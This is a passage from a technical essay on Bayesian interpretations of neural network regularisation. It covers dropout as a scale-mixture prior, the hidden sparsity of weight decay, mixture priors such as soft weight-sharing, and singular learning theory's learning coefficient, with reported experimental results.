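The weights of a unit share a scale because dropout applies noise to the whole unit. A variant called DropConnect applies separate noise to each weight, so each weight has its own scale instead of sharing one. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that this may be why fewer people use DropConnect than dropout.

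An earlier version of the argument, *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (Nalisnick, Anandkumar and Smyth, 2015), describes the noise as "becoming a hyperprior". Multiplicative noise fits Gelman and Vehtari's wording much better than weight decay does, because the noise distribution sits one level above the weights. The 2015 paper also credits the statisticians Kuo and Mallick, who put on-off indicators into a linear regression more than a decade before dropout. They wanted to estimate the probability that each variable belonged in the model rather than improve predictions.

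To see what kind of weights the noise favours, the 2015 paper estimates each unit's scale from the data and substitutes it into the prior. For a unit with $d$ outgoing weights $v_k$, the resulting penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\cdot\frac{d}{1+\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(v_k)\big/\sum_k v_k^2},$$

where the variances are those of the posterior. A unit can reduce this penalty in two ways. Its weights can go to zero, or their posterior variance can become large, which happens when the predictions hardly change as the weights are rescaled. In the paper's experiments, a pruning rule based on this idea removed at least 20% more of the weights than the usual signal-to-noise rule before test error rose steeply. The derivation needs continuous noise, however, so it does not cover on-off dropout directly. It also learns the scales, whereas ordinary dropout keeps its noise distribution fixed.

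### When the dropout prior is improper

The slab in the dropout prior comes from weight decay. Without weight decay, σ₀ is in effect infinite and the slab is flat over the whole number line. The prior is then improper, meaning its integral is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution.

Suppose we measure one weight as 3, with noise of variance 1, and give the spike and the slab equal prior probability. If the slab has a standard deviation of 10, the posterior odds are almost 9 to 1 for the slab. If it has a standard deviation of 1,000, they are 11 to 1 for the spike, because the slab now spreads most of its probability over values far too large to fit the measurement. As the slab widens further, the odds on the spike grow without limit. Training with dropout but no weight decay works well in practice, so it cannot approximate exact inference under this limiting prior. Nalisnick and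 colleagues accept that a broader Gaussian needs a compensating change in the noise distribution.

A different Bayesian account, by Kingma and colleagues, implies a prior proportional to $1/|w|$, which is also improper. Hron and colleagues later showed that the posterior is improper too. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) describes the resulting problems as impossible to fix. The scale-mixture account avoids them as long as the network also has weight decay.

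### What dropout training optimises

The exact result concerns the model. Training is another matter, because dropout does not compute the posterior of that model or even its MAP estimate. With the random scales averaged out, the objective for a MAP estimate of the weights would be

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[p(y\mid X,w,\xi)\big]-\frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\sum w^2.$$

Dropout averages the log-likelihood over many random masks (on-off patterns). By Jensen's inequality, this average is never larger than the logarithm of the average likelihood, so dropout combined with weight decay maximises a lower bound on the objective above.

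The gap depends on how much the predictions vary from mask to mask. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 under half the masks and 0.4 under the rest. The logarithm of the average is −0.69, and the average logarithm is nearly the same at −0.71. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of the average is still −0.69, but the average logarithm is −1.20. Dropout therefore penalises disagreement between masks far more than the scale-mixture model does, and some of its regularising effect may come from this gap rather than from the prior.

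The bound also does not distinguish between two different models. In automatic relevance determination, a unit has one scale for the whole data set, so we can learn about it from the data. The second model draws a new scale for every example, so there is nothing lasting to learn about the unit. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) proves the same inequality for this second model. Because the log-likelihood is a sum over examples, its average over masks is the same for both models, and so is the dropout objective.

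Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) show in *Pushing the bounds of dropout* that the dropout objective is a lower bound for infinitely many models, which share the same weights but average over masks in different ways. The bound is exact for the deterministic network with dropout switched off. They trained a language model with dropout on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and evaluated it with varying amounts of noise. Its loss on the training text fell steadily from 2.878 with full noise to 2.731 with none. Melis and colleagues conclude that dropout mainly trains a deterministic network and only secondarily a random one. These training losses bear on which model dropout fits but don't show which one generalises best.

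The most serious gap for explaining generalisation is that dropout never updates the scales. It draws masks with their prior probabilities throughout training, so a useless unit is on as often as an essential one. A full treatment of the hierarchical model would use the data to update those probabilities. Ordinary dropout may still drive a useless unit's weights towards zero, but it does not infer how many units to keep.

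Nalisnick and colleagues tested an objective that restores part of this missing step by giving more weight to masks under which the network fits the data well. With enough masks per step, it converges to the exact marginal objective. It gave lower test error than published dropout results on six of seven small regression tasks. On the concrete-strength data, for example, the error fell from 4.81 to 4.05. Test log-likelihood also improved on six of the seven. But weighting masks by rank instead of likelihood gave lower error on five of the tasks, so the more faithful approximation was not usually the better predictor. The range of noise was also limited. On one data set the dropout rate was only 0.5%, and training at 50% did not converge without many more hidden units.

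### Learning the number of layers

The same construction can work on whole layers. A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, so a layer whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. Nalisnick and colleagues give all the weights in each layer a shared random scale and call the result automatic depth determination. When the scale is written as noise, this amounts to stochastic depth, an existing method that skips layers at random during training. Multiplying a unit's scale by its layer's scale gives a hierarchy that shrinks weights at both the unit and layer levels.

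They fitted these priors to residual networks with two hidden layers, estimating the scales along with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over the weights. The combined prior had an average rank of 2.0 among six methods on the seven regression tasks, against 4.4 for dropout, but the ranks have wide, overlapping error bars. Its error was lower than dropout's on the concrete data (3.76 against 4.50) and higher on the energy-efficiency data (0.85 against 0.47). The figures for the other methods came from earlier papers, so the inference method, and in some cases the whole model, differed as well as the prior. A network with a single skip connection is also a weak test of whether a prior can choose the right depth.

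### The sparsity hidden in weight decay

Ordinary weight decay appears to be the opposite of a prior that switches units off, since a squared penalty shrinks small weights only gently. For many networks this is misleading. Suppose that a network uses a weight $w$ only as a product $uv$, and that the penalty applies to the factors. For a fixed $w$, the cheapest choice makes the factors equal in size:

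$$\min_{uv=w}\ \tfrac12(u^2+v^2)=|w|.$$

If $w=4$ is written as a product of two factors and weight decay penalises half the sum of their squares, the penalty is 4 for the factors 2 and 2, and 8.5 for 4 and 1. The smallest penalty for any $w$ is $|w|$, so weight decay on the factors acts as an absolute-value penalty on their product, which can set $w$ to exactly zero.

Networks built from ReLU units contain such products already. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged. Let $a$ be the vector of a unit's incoming weights and $b$ the vector of its outgoing weights. Rescaling to the cheapest version makes the two vectors equally long, a result that *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023)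 calls the neural balance theorem. For a network with one hidden layer, the total penalty becomes

$$\sum_{\text{units}}\tfrac12\big(\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{\text{units}}\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert.$$

If we fix the length of every $a$ at 1, the penalty is the sum of the unsquared lengths of the outgoing vectors. This is the group lasso, which removes whole groups of weights at once. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls the effect the "secret sparsity of weight decay". *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang, 2026) extends the equivalence to any activation function that scales similarly.

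*Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) considers a model that adds together the outputs of many small ReLU networks, each with $L$ layers. Under weight decay, this model is equivalent to a sparse regression on features that the small networks learn, with a penalty on the $2/L$ power of each feature's coefficient. The paper uses this equivalence to bound the prediction error. Such a bound can depend on how much the active networks contribute instead of on the number of weights, which is what an explanation of generalisation in overparameterised networks needs.

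The equivalence between a plain Gaussian prior and a sparse one holds only for the minimum of the penalised loss. The product of two Gaussian values does not have a Laplace distribution, since by the table above that would require a Rayleigh-distributed scale. The Gaussian prior does have the structure of automatic relevance determination, because the length of a ReLU unit's incoming vector acts as a random scale that all its outgoing weights share. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* similarly treats a network's output as Gaussian with a random variance, even when the prior on the weights has a fixed scale. But that scale may hardly vary. With 784 incoming weights, as in a network for small images of digits, the lengths differ from unit to unit by only about 2.5%. A typical draw from the prior therefore has nearly equal scales for all its units, while the MAP objective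 favours a few large ones, so we should not expect averaging over the posterior to give the same sparsity as maximising it.

Training also does not reliably reach the sparse minimum. *PathProx* (2022) reports that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces such solutions, and proposes a different algorithm that seeks them directly. Kulick and colleagues also use a different algorithm, which processes one pair of layers at a time. It allowed a wider range of penalty strengths than a standard group penalty without destroying the network, and accuracy was similar.

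### Splitting weights into more factors

In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) write every weight as a product of $D$ factors and apply a squared penalty to each factor. They prove that the factorised problem has the same local and global minima as the original network with the penalty $|w|^{2/D}$. This penalty is the absolute value with two factors, $|w|^{2/3}$ with three and $|w|^{1/2}$ with four, so adding factors pulls small weights towards zero more strongly relative to large ones.

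Kolb and colleagues measured how far they could compress a network while keeping its accuracy within five percentage points of the original's. For ResNet-18, a residual network for images, compression on CIFAR-10 reached 466-fold with two factors, 573-fold with three and 445-fold with four. The best standard pruning method reached 211-fold. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, compression with three factors reached 67-fold, only slightly better than the 60-fold from deleting the smallest weights after training, and with four it reached only 13-fold. Using more than four factors brought no further gain.

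These numbers measure compression with some loss of accuracy allowed, so they do not show that sparsity improves generalisation. One result in the same paper suggests that good generalisation may not require sparsity. With four factors, a small fully connected network trained at a low learning rate stayed dense, yet it generalised as well as one trained at a high learning rate that had lost 99.4% of its weights. The penalty had the same form in both cases, and the learning rate determined whether the network became sparse. Initialisation also mattered, because the product of several small random factors is usually very close to zero, and with standard starting values some weights never moved. Two training runs can therefore have the same implied prior but end up with very different numbers of active weights.

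*Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) applies the idea to groups by multiplying all the weights in a group by the same set of trainable factors. These factors multiply the weights as the random scale does in dropout, but training finds a single value for each factor, as when weights and hyperparameters are optimised jointly, instead of averaging over a distribution.

### Experiments that change the prior

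Arnstad and colleagues tested whether shared scales improve predictions by changing only the prior on a network of 16 hidden units. They sampled the posterior over the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which does not assume that this distribution has a simple shape. They used four separate runs of 1,000 samples each.

Their new prior gives each hidden unit a variance budget and divides it among the unit's incoming weights:

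$$w_{jk}\sim N(0,\ \tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}),\qquad \sum_k \xi_{jk}=1.$$

Here τ is the scale of the whole layer, λ_j is the scale of unit $j$, and the shares ξ_{jk} follow a Dirichlet distribution, so the shares within a unit add up to one. A larger share for one weight into a unit therefore leaves less for the others. One version draws the unit scales from a half-Cauchy distribution, as the horseshoe does, and another uses a half-Student-t distribution with lighter tails.

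The comparison used a simulated problem due to Friedman, in which only five of ten inputs affect the answer, and a data set on predicting the age of abalone shells. The table gives typical prediction errors on test data, in the units of each problem:

| Prior | Friedman, 100 examples | Same, correlated inputs | Friedman, 500 examples | Abalone, 10% of data | Abalone, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
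| Gaussian | 2.60 | 2.55 | 1.15 | 2.92 | 1.99 |
| Horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.11 | 2.58 | 1.95 |
| Dirichlet, half-Cauchy | 2.36 | 1.85 | 1.11 | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| Dirichlet, half-Student-t | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.11 | 2.70 | 1.96 |

With ten inputs the network has 193 weights and biases, so it is mildly overparameterised when trained on 100 examples. With so few examples, the choice of prior makes a large difference, and the best Dirichlet prior gives an error more than a quarter lower than the Gaussian does. With 500 examples the four priors perform almost equally well, as expected from partial pooling. However, the new priors do not consistently outperform the older horseshoe, and the one that does best on the Friedman data is the worst of the three sparse priors on the small abalone sample.

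The Friedman problem also suits these priors unusually well. Half of its inputs are irrelevant, and Arnstad and colleagues set the overall scale by assuming that about four inputs matter. The effect is smaller on a third data set, on breast cancer. All three sparse priors classified 96.5% of the test cases correctly and the Gaussian prior 93.9%, a difference of three patients out of 114.

The clearest advantage of the Dirichlet priors was in pruning. On the abalone data, the error stayed nearly constant until Arnstad and colleagues had removed about 90% of the weights under the half-Cauchy version and 80% under the half-Student-t version. Under the Gaussian and horseshoe priors, it began to rise when they had removed 40–50%. The Dirichlet priors also gave the lowest effective number of parameters on the Friedman data with 100 examples. A good fit therefore needed far fewer weights than the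 network contained, and these priors concentrated the fit in those few. But with all the abalone data, the Gaussian network predicted almost equally well without being sparse.

Habscheid and Glaubitz (2026), in *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors*, worked with larger networks. Their problem was to recover signals with sudden jumps, which require a few very large weights among many small ones. In their October 2026 study, each unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the unit's input) share one variance. Training alternates between fitting the network with a separate amount of weight decay for each unit and updating those amounts by a formula. For a unit with $m$ incoming weights and an inverse-gamma hyperprior with shape β and scale ϑ, the new variance is

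$$\psi=\frac{\vartheta+\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\beta+1+\tfrac12(m+1)},$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the unit's squared weights plus its suitably scaled squared bias. A unit with large weights thus gets weaker decay in the next round. The constant ϑ keeps the variance above zero and so prevents the collapse of the joint maximum. The denominator, however, counts every incoming weight whether or not the data determine it, which is the practice that MacKay warned against.

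In the first test, networks with more than 12,000 weights and biases were trained to recover a signal from 50 noisy measurements. For each prior, Habscheid and Glaubitz trained 50 networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. Using the better of two ways of choosing the starting points for each prior, the relative error of the average was 0.111 for the hierarchical prior, 0.116 for a Cauchy prior on individual weights and 0.124 for a Gaussian prior. On a blurred signal, the errors were 0.148, 0.863 and 0.197 respectively. The Gaussian prior had a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, whereas the hierarchical prior had scales adjusted to the width of each layer, so the scaling rather than the hierarchy could explain part of the difference.

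A hierarchical prior does not guarantee good predictions when the inference is crude. Amirkhanian and Huber (2025), in *From Overfitting to Reliability*, used Student-t weights in a network with 50 hidden units and trained it in a single pass through unnormalised data, updating the weights with approximate formulas. Their error on the concrete data was 16.8, compared with 13.4 for a competing method with Gaussian weights. It was also more than four times the best error that Nalisnick and colleagues obtained, though they used a different method and set-up.

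None of these experiments repeated the fit with randomly assigned labels to see whether the number of active units changed. Habscheid and Glaubitz did vary the starting point of training, which a prior also leaves out. With the hierarchical prior, the error on the first signal was 0.111 when training started from draws from the prior and 0.192 when it started from standard small random weights. The error of 0.192 is worse than the Gaussian prior's error from either starting point. The Cauchy prior did better from the standard start, with an error of 0.116 compared with 1.49 from prior draws.

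## Mixture priors on weights and the fate of surplus components

Dropout's spike-and-slab prior mixes two distributions in proportions fixed in advance. Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, instead learned the whole mixture during training. The weights, rather than the data, are the items with unknown group membership. This is closer to a hierarchical model than ordinary weight decay is, because the weights jointly determine how strongly the penalty pulls each weight and towards what value.

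Overparameterisation also arises in this method, on a small scale. Nobody knows in advance how many groups the weights should form, so it is natural to allow too many, and the method must then deal with the extra groups.

### Soft weight-sharing

Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero with a force proportional to its size, so it pulls hardest on the large weights that a network may need most. Nowlan and Hinton's conference paper, *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, first considers a prior that mixes a narrow and a broad Gaussian, both centred at zero. If their standard deviations are 0.1 and 1 and their proportions are equal, a weight of 0.1 has an 86% probability of coming from the narrow Gaussian, and the prior pulls it towards zero with a force of 8.6. A weight of 1 almost certainly comes from the broad Gaussian, and the force on it is only 1. An older penalty, weight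 elimination, works in nearly the same way, with an almost flat broad component.

A mixture centred at zero can't make a group of weights agree on any other value. Yet researchers had already improved networks a great deal by forcing chosen sets of weights to be equal, as convolutional networks do when they apply the same filter at every position in an image. Nowlan and Hinton wanted training to find such sets by itself, so they gave each component $j$ its own mean $\mu_j$, variance $\sigma_j^2$ and proportion $\pi_j$. Apart from a normalising term for the noise variance $\sigma_y^2$, the cost is

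$$C=\frac{1}{2\sigma_y^2}\sum_c (y_c-t_c)^2-\sum_i\log\sum_j \pi_j\,N(w_i\mid\mu_j,\sigma_j^2),$$

where $y_c$ is the network's output on training case $c$ and $t_c$ is the right answer. The responsibility of component $j$ for weight $w_i$ is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,N(w_i\mid\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,N(w_i\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)},$$

and the slope of the penalty with respect to that weight is

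$$\sum_j r_{ij}\,\frac{w_i-\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

Each component pulls a weight towards the component's mean, and the pull is stronger when the component has a higher responsibility for the weight or a smaller variance. The components start out wide, so the weights are only loosely grouped at first. As weights gather around a component's mean, the component narrows and pulls them more strongly.

Nowlan and Hinton adjust the weights and the mixture together. This joint maximisation has the same flaw as optimising τ along with the weights. The density is infinite when a component shrinks onto a single weight. They optimise the logarithm of each $\sigma_j$, which keeps the variances positive and slows their decline but does not remove the infinite peak.

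Their main test was a task called shift detection. The input is a string of ten random bits followed by the same string moved one place to the left or right, with the end bit wrapping round, and the network has to say which way it moved. The network had 101 weights and only 100 training cases. Nowlan and Hinton trained it ten times with each method, from the same ten starting points, and averaged the results:

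| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 67.3% |
| Early stopping | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Weight elimination | 100% | 89.8% |
| Soft weight-sharing, 5 components | 100% | 95.6% |
| Soft weight-sharing, 10 components | 100% | 97.1% |

Early stopping ends training when the error on a validation set stops falling. The other methods all fitted the training cases perfectly, yet their test accuracies differ by up to thirty percentage points. This is good evidence that a prior can determine which of many perfect fits a network ends up with, and that the choice matters. The task was a favourable one, though, because Nowlan and Hinton picked it knowing that good solutions contain many repeated weights.

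Doubling the number of components from five to ten did no harm, although it added 15 parameters to the prior of a network with 101 weights. In a typical solution with ten components, five formed distinct peaks, three spread out very widely, and the proportions of the other two went to zero. No important peak lay at a weight of zero, which may be why weight elimination did less well, since it assumes that a network has many weights to discard.

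The second task was to predict each year's sunspot number from those of earlier years, with training data up to 1920 and test data from 1921 to 1955. The error, as a fraction of the variance of the series, was 0.072 with eight components and 0.077 with three. Weight elimination had reached 0.086 and a standard statistical model 0.097, though each of those two figures came from a single run. The method learned a quite different prior from the one it learned on the first task, and each prior suited its task. Here the mixture looked like one narrow and one broad Gaussian, both centred near zero, which is roughly what weight elimination assumes.

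### Mixture priors in larger networks

Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, revived the method to make networks smaller. They retrained already trained networks with a mixture of 17 components, fixing one component's mean at zero and its mixing proportion at 0.999. They then replaced each weight with the mean of the component most responsible for it, which left most weights at zero and only a handful of distinct values. A fully connected network for recognising handwritten digits then took up 64 times less storage, while its accuracy fell from 0.9811 to 0.9806.

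In that experiment the component variances collapsed to zero. A weight assigned to a component with zero variance can no longer change, even if another value would suit the network better. To prevent this, Ullrich and colleagues proposed an inverse-gamma hyperprior on the variances. Its density falls exponentially as a variance approaches zero, faster than any power, which removes the infinite peak.

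Surplus components in these experiments tended to merge. In a convolutional network for the same digits, 17 components merged into about six, because each mean attracts nearby weights, which in turn attract other means. Results were weaker on a residual network with 2.7 million weights, where compressing it by a factor of 45 raised the error from 6.5% to 8.5%. The method was too slow for a network with 138 million weights.

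Federici, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Improved Bayesian Compression*, ran soft weight-sharing again and compressed the fully connected network by a factor of only 34. Combining it with a form of dropout that learns a separate noise level for each weight raised the factor to 161, and compressed the convolutional network by a factor of 482. After compression, the fully connected network's accuracy was 98.24%, against 98.39% with ordinary weight decay, and the convolutional network's was 99.14%, against 99.13%. The mixture prior made the networks much smaller but hardly changed their accuracy. Both teams started from trained networks, so whatever made these networks generalise was there before they applied the mixture prior. Ullrich and colleagues multiplied the logarithm of the prior by 0.005, so they weren't seeking the MAP estimate under the mixture they wrote down.

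Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested whether a learned mixture prior would lead a network trained from scratch to a better solution. They treat the prior as a code, in which a more probable set of weights takes fewer bits to send. The best network is the one that gives the shortest message for weights and labels together. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The test was harder than usual because it used string lengths that the network had not seen in training.

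| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Mixture prior | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Mixture prior | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built network generalises perfectly and scores millions of bits better under the mixture objective than the networks found by training. This advantage had almost no effect on training, which never came close to finding the hand-built network from random weights. Shaw and colleagues looked for the reason in a simpler two-layer network and found that the learned prior had collapsed into a single peak, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones.

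### Why extra components can be harmless

In Shaw and colleagues' code, a weight that doesn't affect the output can add nothing to the code length, because its posterior can equal its prior. For a similar reason, a Bayesian can fit a mixture with too many components without overfitting. The clearest results concern ordinary mixtures, where the items are observed data.

Suppose the data come from a mixture of $k_0$ components and we fit $k > k_0$. The larger model can reproduce the true distribution in two ways. It can give an extra component a proportion of zero, which leaves that component's mean and variance arbitrary, or it can duplicate a real component and split the proportion between the two copies. Maximum likelihood does not reliably select either solution. Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, prove that the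 posterior usually concentrates on one of them, and that the prior on the proportions determines which.

The usual prior on proportions is the Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to $\prod_j p_j^{\alpha-1}$. At α = 1 it is uniform, and smaller values make proportions near zero more likely. Let $d$ be the number of parameters in each component. If α is less than $d/2$, the total proportion of the extra components shrinks to zero at a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows. If α is greater than $d/2$, the extra components keep a share of the data and duplicate real ones. The theorem does not cover α = $d/2$.

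The threshold comes from comparing how much prior probability lies near each kind of solution. With $n$ observations we can't detect changes in the distribution much smaller than $n^{-1/2}$, so an extra component is effectively empty if its proportion is below that size. The prior probability of this is of order $n^{-\alpha/2}$. A duplicate has to match a real component in all $d$ parameters, but only to within about $n^{-1/4}$, because an error in one copy can cancel an error in the other and leave only a squared effect. The prior probability of such a match is of order $n^{-d/4}$. Emptying is favoured if $\alpha/2 < d/4$, which is the condition in the theorem.

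For Gaussian components with a known variance, only the mean is free, so $d$ is 1 and the threshold is ½. A uniform prior on the proportions, which is a Dirichlet with parameter 1, is above this threshold and leads to duplicate components. When the mean and variance are both free, the threshold is 1, equal to the uniform prior's parameter. Rousseau and Mengersen used this prior to fit two components to samples of up to 5,000 observations from a single Gaussian. With only the mean free, the two means came together and the proportions never settled. In two dimensions, where each component has more parameters and the threshold is higher, one component emptied. When the parameter equalled the threshold, the outcome varied from sample to sample.

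Their proof also gives an effective number of parameters for the case where the extras empty:

$$d k_0 + (k_0-1) + \sum_{\text{extras}}\alpha_j .$$

If we fit ten components, each with a free mean and variance, to data from three components, using α = ½, the model has 29 parameters but behaves as though it had 11.5, because each surplus component adds half a parameter instead of three. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) suggests α = ½ as a practical choice, but warns that the value of α still affects the results in samples of ordinary size. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) points out that the theorem depends on five conditions, so it doesn't automatically cover every popular prior.

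The theorem doesn't apply to Nowlan and Hinton's two empty components. Their components have a free mean and variance, and they put no prior on the proportions. This is equivalent to setting α = 1, the case the theorem leaves open. They also maximise, whereas the theorem assumes averaging, and the "observations" in their mixture are weights that keep changing during training.

### From surplus components to surplus weights

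Surplus hidden units behave much like surplus components. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output, just as an empty component can have any mean. If two units have the same incoming weights, their total outgoing weight can be split between them in any proportion, just as the data can be split between duplicate components.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and the data constrain every direction in parameter space. Otherwise the model is singular. Mixtures and neural networks are singular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, remarks that almost any model built to extract hidden structure will be singular.

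The distinction matters because the standard estimate of the marginal likelihood assumes a regular model. For a regular model with $d$ parameters, minus the log marginal likelihood is approximately the training loss plus $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, where the second term is a penalty for complexity, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images, the penalty is about 5.4 million nats. Guessing every label at random from ten classes would give a loss of only 115,000 nats, so by this estimate guessing would always score better than the network. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) points out that the formula should not be applied to neural networks, because they are not regular models.

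For singular models, Watanabe gives the correct formula:

$$-\log p(D)\approx nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n,$$

where $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss on the training data at the best possible weights. The number λ, which has nothing to do with the penalty strength of the earlier sections, is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, at least 1. What remains after these terms stays bounded as $n$ grows. In a regular model λ is $d/2$ and $m$ is 1, which gives back the standard formula. In a singular model λ can be much smaller, and if the prior is positive everywhere and the model can represent the truth, λ is never larger than $d/2$.

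As in the mixture theorem, the complexity penalty depends on how much prior probability lies near an optimal solution. As ε shrinks, the prior probability of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best falls roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$. With $n$ examples, the data can't rule out settings within about $1/n$ of the best. Setting ε to $1/n$ and taking minus the logarithm gives the two complexity terms in Watanabe's formula.

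### A model with one parameter too many

The smallest useful example is the regression $y=abx$ plus noise, which has two parameters where one would do. Let $x$ and the noise both have variance 1, and let the true slope be zero. The expected loss then exceeds its minimum by $a^2b^2/2$, so the perfect solutions are the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, which cross at the origin. The solutions with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ form a band around these lines that widens towards the origin. This band's prior probability is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so λ is ½ and $m$ is 2.

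At $n$ = 10,000, log $n$ is 9.2, so counting two parameters gives a complexity penalty of 9.2 nats. The singular formula gives 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 nats. Both formulas leave out a constant, but this case is small enough to check them by evaluating the integral. If $a$ and $b$ have standard Gaussian priors and the fitted slope is exactly zero, the integral gives a penalty of 3.2 nats. The singular formula is off by less than one nat, and the parameter count is off by six.

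The plain regression $y=cx$ has only one parameter, but its penalty is 4.6 nats, so here the model with the surplus parameter has the smaller penalty. This is because the surplus parameter changes the prior on the slope. The product of two Gaussian values is more likely to be very close to zero, the true slope here, than a single Gaussian value is. If the true slope is 1 instead, the perfect solutions form a smooth curve, $ab=1$. Then λ is still ½ but $m$ is 1, so at this level of approximation the penalty is 4.6 nats, the same as for the plain regression.

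The formula is also directly linked to generalisation, because the marginal likelihood is the product of the predicted probabilities of each example given those before it. The complexity penalty is therefore the total excess loss incurred while learning. When this total grows like λ log $n$, the next prediction has an expected excess loss of about λ/$n$. Murfet and colleagues give this result for predictions averaged over the posterior. For a single fitted setting of the weights, such as the MAP estimate, the excess is $C/n$, where $C$ is generally larger than λ in singular models. $C$ equals λ in regular models, so averaging reduces the excess loss at this order only in singular models.

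### Tests on mixtures and small networks

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, checked the formula on a mixture small enough to estimate the marginal likelihood by brute force. They fitted two Gaussians with known variance, which left three parameters, the two means and a proportion. They simulated 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes between 50 and 100, and averaged the likelihood of each data set over ten million draws from the prior. They plotted twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the likelihood of the true distribution, against log $n$.

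When the data came from two Gaussians, the slope was −2.98, close to the −3 that a count of three parameters predicts. When the data came from one Gaussian, the slope was −1.62, and the −1.5 that the singular formula predicts lay within the error band. Only the true distribution differed between the two cases, since the model and prior were the same. Rousseau and Mengersen's argument also gives 1.5 parameters, one for the single mean that the data require and half for a duplicate component with one free parameter.

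Over-penalising complexity can lead us to choose too small a model. In another of Drton and Plummer's simulations, the task was to estimate the rank of a matrix of regression coefficients, which was 5. With 300 observations, the standard parameter count led to an estimate of 3 or 4 in virtually every run, while a criterion based on learning coefficients usually found 5. Such a criterion is hard to use, however, because λ depends on the true distribution, which is what we are trying to learn. Drton and Plummer therefore average over the candidate truths. Watanabe instead estimates the marginal likelihood from the average training loss over a flattened posterior, in which the log-likelihood has only 1/log $n$ of its usual weight. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) notes that this estimate omits the log log $n$ term. In the $y=abx$ example, the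 omission would turn 2.4 nats into 4.6.

Murfet and colleagues applied Watanabe's method to networks with five hidden units and 21 parameters, using data generated by networks with three, four or five active units. Their estimates of λ were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56, whereas half the parameter count is 10.5. The estimates rise with the number of active units, as the theory predicts, but the differences are small compared with the reported errors of up to 0.027. The estimates are also surprisingly low. With all five units active, the obvious surplus is one parameter per unit, because each unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled, and removing that surplus would give λ = 8. Murfet and colleagues conclude that the loss is far from quadratic near the solutions. Their sampler may also have explored too little of the posterior, and there was no exact value to check it against.

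They also compared predictions on data from small random networks, freezing the early layers at their MAP values and sampling the posterior of only the last layer or the last two. In all four designs, this gave a lower test error than using the MAP estimate throughout. In one design, sampling the last two layers gave an excess loss of 3.1/$n$, compared with 5.3/$n$ for the MAP estimate. The Gaussian approximation around the MAP estimate did far worse than either, with coefficients above 1,000 for the last layer alone. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) reports that variational methods, which replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, have a different coefficient on log $n$ in singular models. A bound from such a method therefore may not give the correct penalty for complexity, even when $n$ is large.

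### Estimates for trained networks

Recent work mostly measures the learning coefficient around one trained set of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains this local version as a measure of how much room there is near the solution. A low value means that many nearby weight settings have almost the same loss. In the usual estimator, due to Lau and colleagues, one adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights wander around the trained solution $w^*$, and records how far the loss rises on average:

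$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\mathbb{E}[nL_n(w)]-nL_n(w^*)}{\log n}.$$

The estimate needs only training data, so it could be the quantity that the Bayesian reading has to supply, one that differs between networks that fit equally well but generalise differently. A natural test is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early on but starts to generalise only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this theory to grokking and notes that the local coefficient is the practical one to use, because training rarely finds the weights with the lowest possible loss. If the coefficient is the right quantity, estimates of it should fall at about the time a network starts to generalise, even though the training loss has hardly changed. Even then, the coefficient might track one network through training but fail to rank networks of different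 sizes by how well they will predict.
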